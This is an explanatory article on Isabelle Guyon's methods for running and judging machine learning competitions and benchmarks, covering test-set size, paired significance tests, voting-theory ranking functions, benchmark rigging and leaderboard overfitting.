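# Isabelle Guyon on how to run and judge AI competitions and benchmarks

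## How large a test must be: contests from 1998 to 2020

Isabelle Guyon is a French-born machine learning researcher, a professor at Université Paris-Saclay and, since October 2022, a research director at Google DeepMind. At Bell Labs she worked on handwriting recognition and, in 1992, invented the support vector machine with Bernhard Boser and Vladimir Vapnik. This method for sorting data into classes became a standard tool. She has organised machine learning contests since 2003, and in 2011 she founded ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs them. Over the same years she has written, mostly with co-authors, about how to tell whether a contest's winner had the best method.

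Researchers compare methods mainly through benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and metric (the formula that turns predictions into a score), so anyone can try a new method under the same conditions as the old ones. A challenge, or competition, runs for a limited time, and its organisers rank entries by a scoring rule fixed in advance. Most challenges have a leaderboard, a published table of scores that changes as entries come in. Many leave a benchmark behind when they close.

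Both depend on splitting the data. In *How to judge a competition*, a chapter of a book on contests that Guyon co-edited, Pavão describes the usual three parts. Participants build their models on the training set, which comes with the right answers, or labels. In the development phase, they submit predictions for the validation set, whose labels they don't get, and see a score as often as the rules allow. The test set decides the winner in the final phase, and participants see no score on it until the contest ends. Without a test set, people would tune their entries to the leaderboard, a problem that has its own research literature.

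The inventor of a method could do all this alone, as happens in most published comparisons. But the inventor then also chooses the datasets, the split and how much effort goes into tuning the rival methods, and each choice can unintentionally bias the result. In *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, Guyon (2003) complained that results in one subfield were hard to compare because most came from different data or different splits. If a third party picks the data, keeps the labels and scores everyone in the same way, inventors no longer make those choices, though luck can still affect the result.

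### The formula

A score on a test set is an estimate of a method's true score, the one it would get on an endless supply of similar examples. If the organisers had drawn another thousand examples from the same source, every entry would have scored a little differently and some would have changed rank. An error bar is a range that shows how far the measured score may lie from the true one.

Guyon's formula gives the number of test examples that will shrink the error bar to a chosen size. Guyon, in *Competitions and Benchmarks*, the slides of a 2023 tutorial, starts from a simple baseline method run on some sample data. Each example yields a loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was. Call the mean loss μ and its standard deviation σ, for the level of performance expected of the top entries. If the n test examples are independent, the average of their losses has a standard error of σ/√n,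 so an error bar of k standard errors extends kσ/√n to either side. (With normally distributed noise, k = 1 gives a 68% confidence interval and k = 2 a 95% one.) Now require that this distance be at most a fraction 10^(−v) of the mean itself, where v is the number of significant digits wanted:

k × σ / √n ≤ 10^(−v) × μ

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the smallest test set that will do:

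n = k² × 10^(2v) × σ² / μ²

One significant digit, v = 1, means an error bar a tenth the size of the score, as in 10 ± 1.

For classification the formula collapses into something an organiser can do in their head. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the mean is the error rate p and the variance is p(1 − p). Then σ²/μ² equals (1 − p)/p, which is close to 1/p when p is small. With the least demanding settings, k = 1 and v = 1, what remains is

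n = 100 / p

or np = 100. In other words, the test should be large enough for the best entry to make about a hundred mistakes. A count of a hundred rare and independent events typically varies by about ten, the square root of a hundred, and ten in a hundred is the one significant digit. The symmetric error bar is also safe at that size: 37steps, a blog on pattern recognition, puts the minimum for it at about ten expected errors.

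For an expected error rate of 1%, the rule gives 10,000 examples. The standard error is then √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the organiser can report 1.0% ± 0.1. Reporting a second significant digit, 1.00% ± 0.01, takes 100 times as many examples, or a million. Keeping the ±0.1 margin but raising the confidence from 68% to 95% takes 40,000 examples, four times the original number.

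The p in the rule is the eventual winner's error rate, which nobody knows beforehand. Pavão suggests using human error as one possible estimate and, where some classes are rare, applying the rule to the smallest class. Because the required size depends on p, better methods need bigger tests. In *Challenge design roadmap*, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) call it a common mistake to reserve a fixed share of the data for testing, typically 10%, before working out the error bars. A test needs 1,000 examples if the winner is expected to err 10% of the time, and 10,000 if the winner is expected to err 1% of the time. So a benchmark that separated methods well when it came out can be ten times too small a few years later because the methods have improved.

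### What the 1998 paper guarantees

The rule goes back to handwriting recognition. In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul, Schwartz and Vapnik (1998) studied how many characters a test needs for its results to be meaningful. In their example, the expected character error rate is around 1% and the test set has at least 10,000 statistically independent characters. If the best recogniser's error rate on that test is E, they guarantee with 95% confidence that its expected error rate is no worse than 1.25 E and that a difference of 0.3 E between two recognisers is significant.

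If the best recogniser scores 1%, its true error rate is therefore at most 1.25%, and a rival at 1.3% is worse by more than chance would explain, though chance might explain a rival's score of 1.2%. The 1.3% threshold is roughly what one gets by treating the two scores as independent measurements, because the difference between 1.0% and 1.3% then has a standard error of about 0.15 points, and 0.3 is twice that.

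The test examples need to be statistically independent. Guyon and colleagues suggest collecting 100 characters from each of 100 writers, because 10,000 characters from a single writer would mostly measure how well the recogniser reads that person's handwriting. The same problem arises with medical data when each patient contributes several images. Pavão advises keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, since otherwise a model can score well by recognising patients from the training data.

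### Why a paired test sees more

Two entries in a contest are normally scored on the same test examples, so their scores are correlated. Both tend to get the hard examples wrong and the easy ones right. Separate error bars ignore this correlation, so they overstate the uncertainty about which entry is better.

Suppose entry A makes 100 errors on 10,000 examples and entry B makes 120. Their error rates are 1.0% and 1.2%, their error bars overlap, and the gap of 0.2 E falls short of the 1998 threshold. But if they share 95 of those errors, they disagree on only 30 examples, of which A gets 5 wrong and B gets 25 wrong. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and 30 tosses would be very unlikely to split as unevenly as 25 to 5. McNemar's test, published in 1947, formalizes this comparison, using only the examples that exactly one entry gets right. If A and B had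 shared no errors, they would have disagreed on 220 examples, with A wrong on 100 and B wrong on 120, a split well within chance.

So overlapping error bars are weak evidence of a tie, at least when all entries are scored on the same test set. The University of Groningen's *Confidence limits for a recognition rate p as a function of Nsamples*, a web page from the mid-1990s that grew out of discussions with Guyon and Makhoul among others, gives an extreme example of dependence. Two recognisers each read half of the characters correctly, but opposite halves. Their scores are identical even though the systems are quite different, and a clever combination of the two would read every character correctly. McNemar's test can show only which of two entries errs more often, so it would also find no difference here, since each recogniser is right in half of the disagreements.

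### The 2003 feature selection challenge

Guyon put both ideas, the rule for test size and the paired test, into her first large contest. It ran in the autumn of 2003 in connection with NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, and its subject was feature selection: choosing which of many input variables a model should use. Escalante and Kruchinina, in *Academic Competitions*, count it among the oldest machine learning competitions to withhold test data from the participants. (The organisers gave out the test inputs at the start and held back the labels.)

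In *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues describe five two-class classification datasets whose identity they kept secret. They added "probes" to each dataset, which are useless features made to look like the real ones. One way to make a probe is to shuffle a real feature's values among the examples, which keeps their distribution but removes any relation to the class. A good selection method should discard most of the probes.

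| Dataset | Task | Features | Share of probes | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Cancer or not, from mass spectra | 10,000 | 30% | 100 | 700 |
| Dexter | Text classification | 20,000 | 50% | 300 | 2,000 |
| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50% | 800 | 800 |
| Gisette | Handwritten 4 or 9 | 5,000 | 50% | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Madelon | Artificial | 500 | 96% | 2,000 | 1,800 |

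(The results paper prints 30% for Gisette, but Guyon's design memo counts 2,500 probes among the 5,000 features.)

The memo applies the rule to Arcene, where a plain support vector machine had an error rate of 15%. Dividing 100 by 0.15 gives 667, which Guyon rounded up to 700 test examples. The best entries later had error rates of around 15% too, so her estimate was about right. Some of the spectra existed in duplicate, and she averaged the duplicates so that the test examples would be independent and simple statistical tests would apply.

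During the twelve-week development period, participants could submit predictions for the validation sets and see their scores immediately. The contest drew 78 research groups and 1,863 validation entries. To enter the final ranking, a group had to submit results on all five test sets, with at most five entries. Twenty groups qualified at the December 1 deadline.

The organisers compared every pair of entries on every dataset, using McNemar's test at a 5% risk of error to decide whether one was more accurate than the other. The better entry gained a point and the worse lost one. If the test could not rule out luck, the entry that used fewer features won, provided the numbers of features differed by more than 5%. Otherwise, the entry with the smaller share of probes among its features won. The organisers added up each entry's points on each dataset, divided by the number of opponents, and averaged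 over the five datasets.

Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won by combining Bayesian neural networks with Dirichlet diffusion trees, a clustering method. Their average error was 6.84% (with the two classes weighted equally) and they scored 88 out of a possible 100. Oddly for a feature selection contest, their winning entry used 80% of the features, and nearly half of those were probes. Another of Neal's entries used under 5% of the features, few of them probes, but its error was 8.2% and it scored 69. This is partly because the scoring rule counted the number of features only when accuracy did not separate the entries, and Guyon and colleagues say that the rule favoured accuracy over compactness. They also concluded that removing meaningless features is not critical to classifying well.

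Several groups used the same type of classifier but got significantly different results. The organisers suspected that the differences came from hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses before training begins. If they were right, the ranking partly measured the teams' skill and patience, and a larger test set would only have measured that more precisely.

### Many datasets at once

One solution is to have software make the design choices that an expert would otherwise make. The attempt to do this is called automated machine learning, or AutoML. After two contests in 2006 that moved in this direction, Guyon and her collaborators ran the AutoML challenges from 2015 to 2018. Participants submitted code, and the organisers ran it on datasets the participants had not seen. Escalante and colleagues say this arrangement keeps data confidential, gives everyone equal computing time and leaves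 fewer chances to cheat, among other advantages. The AutoML challenges used tables of data. Their successor, AutoDL (2019–2020), used raw data, with separate rounds for images, speech, text and time series. Its organisers formatted 66 datasets.

An entry now had one score per dataset, and the organisers had to merge these scores into a single ranking. That ranking depended on the choice of datasets as well as the choice of test examples, since a different selection of datasets might have put the entries in a different order. Pavão measured both effects with the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples with replacement from existing results to see how much a score or a ranking varies between samples. It takes little compute because nothing has to be retrained. On both AutoML and AutoDL results, the entries' ranks moved more when he redrew the datasets than when he redrew the examples within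 each dataset, and adding test examples to each dataset does little to reduce that larger variation.

Pavão checked how many test examples are enough to rank entries consistently. He used each AutoDL dataset with fewer than 50,000 test examples and tried test sizes from a single example up to the full set. At each size, he drew that many examples with replacement, ranked the entries on them, and repeated this 5,000 times. He then computed Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all 5,000 rankings are the same. Below 1,000 examples, the rankings were unstable. Near 10,000, W was close to 1 for most datasets.

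Guyon's rule gives the same range for error rates between 1% and 10%, but it sets the error bar on one entry's score. Whether a ranking is stable also depends on how far apart the entries' scores are. The AutoDL entries were well separated, and Pavão expects a contest with more entries and closer scores to need more than 10,000 examples. In her slides, Guyon treats a stable ranking as the real goal and recommends a dry run to check for it.

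Even in a carefully organised contest, the gap between two entries can be smaller than the error bar. Guyon's 2003 rules used the number of features as a tie-break in such cases. The 2022 Cross-Domain Meta-Learning challenge, which she co-organised, was less strict. Its proposal, which Escalante and colleagues reprint as a model, provides for 95% confidence intervals but describes them as merely indicative and does not use them to declare ties. Many countries regulate gambling, so contest rules often state that "this is a skill-based contest in which chance plays no role". Pavão doubts that this is always accurate and cites the 2020 Global Wheat Detection contest on the competition platform Kaggle, in which entrants wrote programs to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields.

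The top three entrants shared $15,000, while the fourth, who lost to third place by 0.0001, won nothing. If, for illustration, an entry's scores on single photographs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an error bar as small as that gap would require a million photographs. A paired comparison might need far fewer, depending on how often the two programs disagreed.

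## Ranking algorithms as if they stood for election: 2021

Most organisers who need to merge scores from many datasets, as in the AutoML and AutoDL challenges, average either the scores or each entry's ranks across the datasets. The two rules can produce different winners from the same results. Pavão, Vaccaro and Guyon compared such rules in *Judging competitions and benchmarks*, at the ESANN conference in 2021, by treating a contest as an election with the algorithms as candidates and the tasks as judges.

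Voting theorists have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century. The starting point is a score matrix, with one row per candidate and one column per judge. A ranking function turns the matrix into one overall score per candidate, and sorting those scores gives the ranking.

### Six ranking functions

Pavão gives a small matrix in his chapter on judging that shows how much the choice of function can matter:

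| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The mean and the median use the scores directly. Average rank, which voting theorists call the Borda count, replaces a candidate's score on each task with its place on that task, then averages the places. Tied candidates each get the average of the places they would jointly fill.

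The other three functions compare candidates in pairs. With n candidates, the overall score of candidate u is

f(u) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ w(u, v)

where the sum runs over all opponents v, and w(u, v) measures how well u did against v. The functions differ only in w. In the table, u_k is u's score on task k, and m is the number of tasks.

| Ranking function | How it scores candidate u | Result for the matrix above |
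|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of u's scores | A first (0.625), B and C tied (0.6) |
| Median | Middle of u's scores | A and C tied (0.6), B last (0.55) |
| Average rank | Average of u's places (lower is better) | All three tied (2) |
| Success rate | w = share of tasks on which u_k > v_k | All three tied (0.375) |
| Copeland's method | w = 1 if u beats v on more tasks than v beats u, 0.5 if they are level, 0 otherwise | All three tied (0.5) |
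| Relative Difference | w = 1/m × Σ (u_k − v_k)/(u_k + v_k) | A (0.029), C (−0.011), B (−0.017) |

Pavão and his co-authors coined the name Relative Difference for a method that divides the gap between two scores by their sum, so 0.4 against 0.2 counts for more than 0.9 against 0.7.

The tie under Copeland's method hides a cycle. A beats B on two of the three tasks that separate them, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Majorities can form a cycle even when each task gives a consistent order.

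### What the theorems rule out

Voting theorists have no agreed right answer to check a ranking against, so they ask which criteria a ranking function satisfies. Under the Condorcet criterion, any candidate who beats every other candidate head to head on a majority of judges must win. Copeland's method guarantees this, but the mean does not. In an example from *The hard problem of ranking* (Pavão, 2023), one candidate beats both rivals head to head, but the mean ranks another first, by 0.8 to 0.775, because that other candidate has a large lead on a single task.

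Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the order of two candidates depends only on how the judges compare those two. Average rank violates IIA. In the matrix above, it ties all three candidates, but A finishes ahead of B if C withdraws, B ahead of C if A withdraws, and C ahead of A if B withdraws. The three pairwise functions can also violate IIA, because each candidate's total includes its results against every other candidate.

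A ranking function is clone-proof if adding or removing near-copies of a candidate leaves the order of the others unchanged. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five. Their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so A wins. Then B's team submits a second entry that always ranks just behind B. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B wins. Copeland's method would still put A first here, although it is not clone-proof in general.

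The mean and the median are clone-proof and satisfy IIA because they score each candidate separately. But the median has an odder flaw, shown in another of Pavão's examples, where a candidate rises from second place to first when the organisers drop two tasks that it had won.

Arrow's theorem, from 1950, shows that some of these failures are unavoidable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates it for benchmarks. The theorem covers any function that uses only the order of the candidates on each task and returns a ranking for every possible combination of orders. With three or more candidates, such a function cannot satisfy IIA and also rank one candidate above another whenever every task does, unless a single task decides the whole ranking.

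The theorem does not apply to the mean, because the mean uses the scores themselves. But the organiser has to assume that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. If scores vary much more on one task than on the others, that task can determine the ranking almost by itself.

Gibbard's theorem (1973) also covers score-based functions. As Pavão states it, every deterministic method has at least one of three flaws: a single judge dictates the result, only two candidates can be ranked, or the method is open to tactical voting, in which judges can do better by misreporting their preferences. Pavão points out that any contest with a single task amounts to picking one judge at random and letting that judge dictate the result.

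### Tactical voting when the judges are tasks

A dataset cannot vote tactically, because its column in the matrix records how the algorithms performed. Gibbard's theorem is therefore little reason to prefer one ranking function to another in a contest on fixed tasks. But participants have an interest in who wins, and they can influence the matrix.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare training a model on a benchmark's test data to bribing a voter. In their analysis, training on a task moves the model to the top of that task's ranking and leaves its rivals in the same order. They compute the smallest number of tasks a developer must "bribe" to put a given model at the top of the whole leaderboard. They use two benchmarks for language models: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

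| Ranking function | MMLU: median number of subjects (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard: median number of tasks (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a model beats, and it gives the same order as average rank when no scores tie. So average rank fails IIA but is unusually resistant to this kind of cheating. The advantage is smaller for models already close to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks were enough for 0.49% of models under mean win rate and for 0.33% under pairwise majority. The analysis assumes that a model gets a perfect score on any task it trains on, which favors the cheater.

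When the judges are people, Gibbard's theorem applies directly. On the leaderboard LMArena, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the votes into a strength score for each language model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain that this is implicitly a Borda count, and they test whether it has the same weaknesses. They used about 100,000 real votes on 55 models. Adding tactical votes equal to up to 10% of the total raised a model by as many as 20 places, even though many of those votes were on pairs that did not include that model. Adding ten copies of another, carefully chosen model raised one model from 19th place to 4th, although most gains from copies were between one and seven places.

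Human judges can also have different tastes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models in which 40% of users dislike every model in the top tier. It proposes giving large groups of like-minded users a model they like near the top, which none of the six functions above was designed to do.

### The experiment

Pavão and colleagues wanted to know how often the theoretical failures happen on real results. A function that violates a criterion in some contrived matrix might satisfy it nearly always in practice. They used six score matrices from five benchmarks:

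| Source of results | Tasks | Algorithms | Agreement between tasks (Kendall's W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDL, scored on predictions | 66 | 13 | 0.38 |
| AutoDL, scored on predictions over time | 66 | 13 | 0.60 |
| AutoML | 30 | 17 | 0.27 |
| Artificial data | 50 | 20 | 0.00 |
| OpenML, a public collection of results | 76 | 292 | 0.32 |
| Statlog, an older comparison of classifiers | 22 | 24 | 0.27 |

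They ran 10,000 bootstrap trials, redrawing both the tasks and the algorithms each time. In each trial they applied every function and recorded the winner's average rank across the tasks and whether the Condorcet winner, if there was one, came first. They also measured generalisation, or how well the overall ranking correlated with the rankings on tasks left out of the draw. This measure comes closest to the purpose of a contest. As Guyon, Pavão and Liu point out in *Machine Learning Competitions*, that purpose is to recommend an algorithm for future tasks, which makes choosing a winner a form of learning.

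The researchers also measured stability in two ways. For the first, they redrew only the tasks 100 times, compared all pairs of the resulting rankings, and repeated the procedure ten times. For the second, they did the same with the algorithms.

The mean and the median were, by construction, perfectly stable when the set of candidates changed, but they did poorly on the choice of winner and on generalisation. Average rank beat them on everything except candidate stability, and Copeland's method and Relative Difference did better still. Of the functions that compare candidates, Copeland's method was the most stable when the set of candidates changed. Relative Difference was by far the most stable of all six functions when the tasks changed.

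Success rate had very poor candidate stability, which is surprising because it normally gives the same order as average rank. They differ here because drawing algorithms with replacement produces exact copies, which tie with each other on every task. Average rank splits a tie between the two candidates, but success rate counts it as a win for neither, so an algorithm drops in the ranking just because it was drawn twice.

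Pavão and colleagues recommended Relative Difference. It handles clones slightly less well than Copeland's method, but they accepted this because organisers can usually keep clones out. Among the simpler averaging methods, they preferred average rank.

### Is Relative Difference a good choice?

Several of the measures favour a particular function by construction. Average rank always picks the candidate with the best average rank, so no other function can beat it on that measure. Copeland's method always puts the Condorcet winner first. The mean and the median cannot change when candidates are added or removed. The real tests are therefore generalisation and stability under changes of task, and Relative Difference had its clearest lead in stability.

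But a function can easily be stable without being right. For example, one that listed the candidates alphabetically would be perfectly stable. Pavão and colleagues traced the stability of Relative Difference to a bias that shows up in a toy case, where two judges rank the candidates in one order and two others rank them in reverse. Every other function produces a tie, while Relative Difference sorts the candidates by how much the judges disagree about them. If one judge drops out, the other functions follow the new majority, but Relative Difference changes less because the bias is still there.

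The direction of the bias depends on whether the organisers record accuracies or error rates. Suppose one algorithm has an accuracy of 0.5 on both of two tasks and another has 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Their mean accuracies are equal. Relative Difference gives the steady algorithm half of −0.4/1.4 + 0.4/0.6, or about +0.19, so it wins. If the same results are recorded as error rates, the steady algorithm again gets +0.19, but the erratic algorithm wins because a higher error rate is worse.

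This happens because the two fractions are −0.4/1.4 and 0.4/0.6, so the same gap of 0.4 counts for more than twice as much where the numbers are small.

This also affects the matrix with candidates A, B and C. Relative Difference ranks them A, C, B on the scores as printed. Converting each score to an error rate (one minus the score) moves B from last to first, giving B, A, C. Subtracting 0.4 from every score, as an organiser might if guessing earned 0.4, gives A, B, C. Each of the other five functions gives the same result in all three versions.

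Negative scores are worse, because the sum of two scores can then be close to zero, which makes the fraction enormous, or below zero, which gives the advantage to the worse candidate. Pavão and colleagues mark four of their six matrices as "globally standardized", which usually means subtracting the mean. If it does here, below-average scores became negative.

Five benchmarks is also a small sample, and the artificial one provides little evidence about generalisation. The algorithms' rankings on its tasks did not agree at all (W = 0.00), so no overall ranking could have predicted their order on a left-out task.

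Pavão's later chapter defines Relative Difference but advises organisers to use average rank, with weights if some judges matter more than others. This is safer because average rank needs no common scale and gives the same ranking whether scores are accuracies or error rates. Relative Difference makes sense only if the scores are positive, zero has a real meaning, and the organisers want to reward consistency.

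### Benchmarks as elections since 2022

Later studies also found that Copeland's method is more stable than average rank when candidates are added or removed. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed eight voting rules for benchmarks in *VOTE'N'RANK* and applied several to GLUE, a set of language understanding tests with 30 systems on its leaderboard. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an added system changed the order of the first two. On average this happened 8.0 times under the Borda count and 2.8 under Copeland's method. On SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, the figures were 5.4 and 0.9. However, Copeland's method left more ties. The choice of rule also moved the human baseline on GLUE up by as many as 13 places.

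Zhang and Hardt asked whether some benchmarks are more fragile than others. They defined diversity as one minus Kendall's W, so a benchmark whose tasks all rank the models alike has a diversity of 0. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they measured how far the ranking could move when they replaced some of the labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on a task but preserves their order. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models and checked whether the order of the top 20% changed.

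In both groups, more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation was 0.96 for the score-based group and 0.61 for the win-rate group, where missing results made diversity harder to estimate. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, while the real contests and benchmarks in the 2021 experiment range from 0.40 to 0.73 by the same formula. An organiser who assembles varied tasks, as the AutoDL team did, should therefore expect a ranking that changes more easily.

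HELM, a large evaluation suite for language models, has used both approaches. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it first used mean win rate because its metrics had different scales. In 2025 a newer version switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which other models are on the list.

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but the rankings produced by real metrics are more orderly. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated metrics as the judges on HELM's version of MMLU. They searched through sets of three models and three metrics and found a majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But across all the comparisons they tested, pairwise majorities gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three accuracy metrics and 81% with one accuracy metric and two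 measures of efficiency. If a cycle appears, they suggest checking whether one model still beats all the others and reporting a shortlist if none does.

Another approach is to choose the judges, here the metrics, more carefully. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) studies how to pick a small set of metrics that represents a larger one. For every r, each candidate must finish in the top r places on about the same share of metrics in the small set as in the full one. Such a set also approximately reproduces the full set's Borda count. The number of metrics needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but it quadruples when the permitted error halves.

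Which ranking function is best depends on how they are compared. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six language models rank each other's answers, combined the rankings in several ways, and compared the results with human preferences from LMArena. On a general test set, the Kemeny-Young method, which looks for the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the judges, did best by one measure of correlation (0.37, against 0.34 for Copeland's method and 0.30 for Borda). By another measure, a different voting rule came first and Borda scored higher than Copeland. The differences were small compared with the variation between questions. Pavão had told his audience in 2023 that comparing ranking functions on several criteria produces another score matrix, so someone has to choose a function to rank the ranking functions.

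## When contestants and organisers overfit: 2019 to 2026

Participants spend weeks trying to raise the scores that every ranking function uses, and a leaderboard shows them which changes helped. Participant overfitting means tuning an entry so closely to the leaderboard data that it does worse on new data.

Contestants can overfit a public leaderboard without training a model. Suppose a two-class contest scores submissions on 1,000 public examples. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that happened to score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. The vote will be about 71% accurate on the leaderboard and 50% accurate on new data. With 10,000 public examples, the same method reaches only about 57% on the leaderboard. In the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize pool, a method of this kind might have lifted someone from about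 150th place into the top ten of the public leaderboard.

Real entrants sometimes climb the leaderboard this way. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes one who led the final public leaderboard after selecting a "lucky spike" in his scores, but came seventh on the private data.

The standard defence is to choose the winner in a final phase that gives participants no feedback. In a January 2022 talk, Guyon and colleagues presented a version that allows only one submission in that phase and uses different datasets from the development phase. Pavão notes that some past contests let people keep tuning during the final phase, which defeats its purpose.

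### How often do contestants overfit?

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides a test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole set, but they see only their public score and aren't supposed to know which examples count towards it. If they overfit, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

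Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private accuracy rose together, so people who improved on the public part had generally made real progress. In the four largest contests, public and private accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst.

Five contests had unusually large gaps. In one, the way the data was split made the two parts differ. The other four had test sets that were very small, or effectively so. One of these had about 4,000 examples, but they came from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, which is also what Guyon's rule gives for an error rate of 1%.

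They did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of its errors would produce a gap as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. But in a test set of 200,000 examples even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the calculation doesn't account for similarities among many of the submissions.

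The study shows that public scores are usually good estimates of private ones, but not that the public leader usually wins. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out changes of rank, because noise alone will reshuffle a tight field. A difference of one percentage point matters little to someone who wants to know roughly how well a method works, but it is a hundred times the margin by which the fourth-place entry missed a prize in the wheat contest.

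It is also unclear why there was so little overfitting. Pavão suggests that either most participants follow good practice or the datasets are large and complex enough to protect against it. Kaggle also limits daily submissions, so we can't tell from the results what would happen without a limit, although Roelofs and colleagues doubt that such limits help much. They studied only Kaggle and included no regression contests.

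### Organisers learn from data too

Even if no participant overfits, the organisers can overfit when they use the final scores to pick a winner. This happens when the winner's lead is due to chance in the final test and does not carry over to new tasks. Pavão, Liu and Guyon studied this problem in *Filtering participants improves generalization in competitions and benchmarks*, at the ESANN conference in 2022. If the winner is meant to do well on new tasks, the final phase that tests the participants is training data for the organisers, who need more data to test their choice.

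Suppose all entrants are equally good and their measured scores vary around the true score with normally distributed noise. Even if nobody has tuned anything to the final data, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score with 10 entrants, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Published records have the same problem. *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (2023) points out that a "state-of-the-art" result is an estimate, with bias and variance.

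If all the entries are equally good, it doesn't matter which one wins. But if one entry is better than all the others by one standard deviation of the noise, it wins about 34% of the time against 9 rivals, about 8% against 99, and less than 2% against 999. Popular competitions may therefore yield worse recommendations, which Guyon and colleagues call the "challenge organization paradox" in their slides.

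Extra entrants make the recommendation worse mainly when many of them are weak. In this example, all the newcomers are weaker than the best entry. If they were as varied in ability as the existing entrants, some would probably be better than anyone before them. If abilities and noise were also normally distributed, the winner's true quality would keep rising on average as the field grew, though more slowly than the winning score.

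Software that tunes models automatically is prone to both kinds of overfitting. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn's *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) divides overfitting into "selection-based" and "adaptive" types, which roughly correspond to the organisers' and the participants' problems, respectively.

### Keeping only the top k

Sports and chess tournaments often have qualifying rounds, and Pavão, Liu and Guyon formalised the same idea for machine learning. The organisers keep the k best participants from the development phase, then pick the one who does best in the final phase, so an entry would have to be lucky in both phases to win by luck.

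The slides have an example with six participants:

| Phase | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Tom | Jerry | Titi | Grosminet | Laurel | Hardy |
| Final | Laurel | Jerry | Grosminet | Tom | Titi | Hardy |

Without a filter, Laurel wins despite coming fifth in the development phase. If k is 2, 3 or 4, the winner is Jerry, who came second in both phases. If k is 1, Tom wins and the final phase has no effect.

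The organisers then check the winner on further tasks. The researchers tried this on four collections of results from their 2021 study: OpenML, AutoDL, AutoML and Statlog. They used separate groups of datasets for the development phase, the final phase and the further tasks. They concluded that filtering reduces organiser overfitting, but a slide covering all four collections includes the warning that it "does not always work".

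To find the best k, they used a simple model of noise. Start with the true ranking of n participants, pick two neighbours at random and swap them, and do this N times. The result is a noisy development ranking. Repeating the procedure from the true ranking gives a final ranking, and repeating it once more gives a ranking on later tasks. If φ = N/n is the number of swaps per participant, the best k is approximately

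k* = round(1 − 1/ln φ)

For φ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 1.43, so k* is 1. For φ = 0.2 and φ = 0.4, it is 1.62 and 2.09, so k* is 2 for both. Pavão, Liu and Guyon describe their formula as "semi-empirical", and the slides restrict it to many participants and small φ. The formula goes to infinity as φ approaches 1 and gives negative numbers just above 1. An organiser also doesn't know φ, because calculating it requires the true ranking.

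Filtering helps little when φ is small. At φ = 0.1, the best participant comes first in about 91% of both development and final rankings, since the model makes the two phases equally noisy. Choosing the development leader, the final leader, or whichever of the development top two does better in the final phase therefore finds the best participant about equally often.

Filtering helps more when noise can lift a weak entry all the way to the top than when it mostly swaps neighbours in the ranking. If the contest with one better entry and 99 equal rivals adds a development phase as noisy as the final, keeping only the top ten from that phase raises the better entry's chance of winning from about 8% to 13%. Averaging the scores from the two phases would raise it to about 16%, but only if the development scores are not inflated.

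### The objection to filtering

If a place in the final depends on the development ranking, participants have a reason to overfit the development data. They can also open several accounts to get more submissions and perhaps more than one of the k places. Organisers who follow the formula will choose a small k, which makes the temptation stronger.

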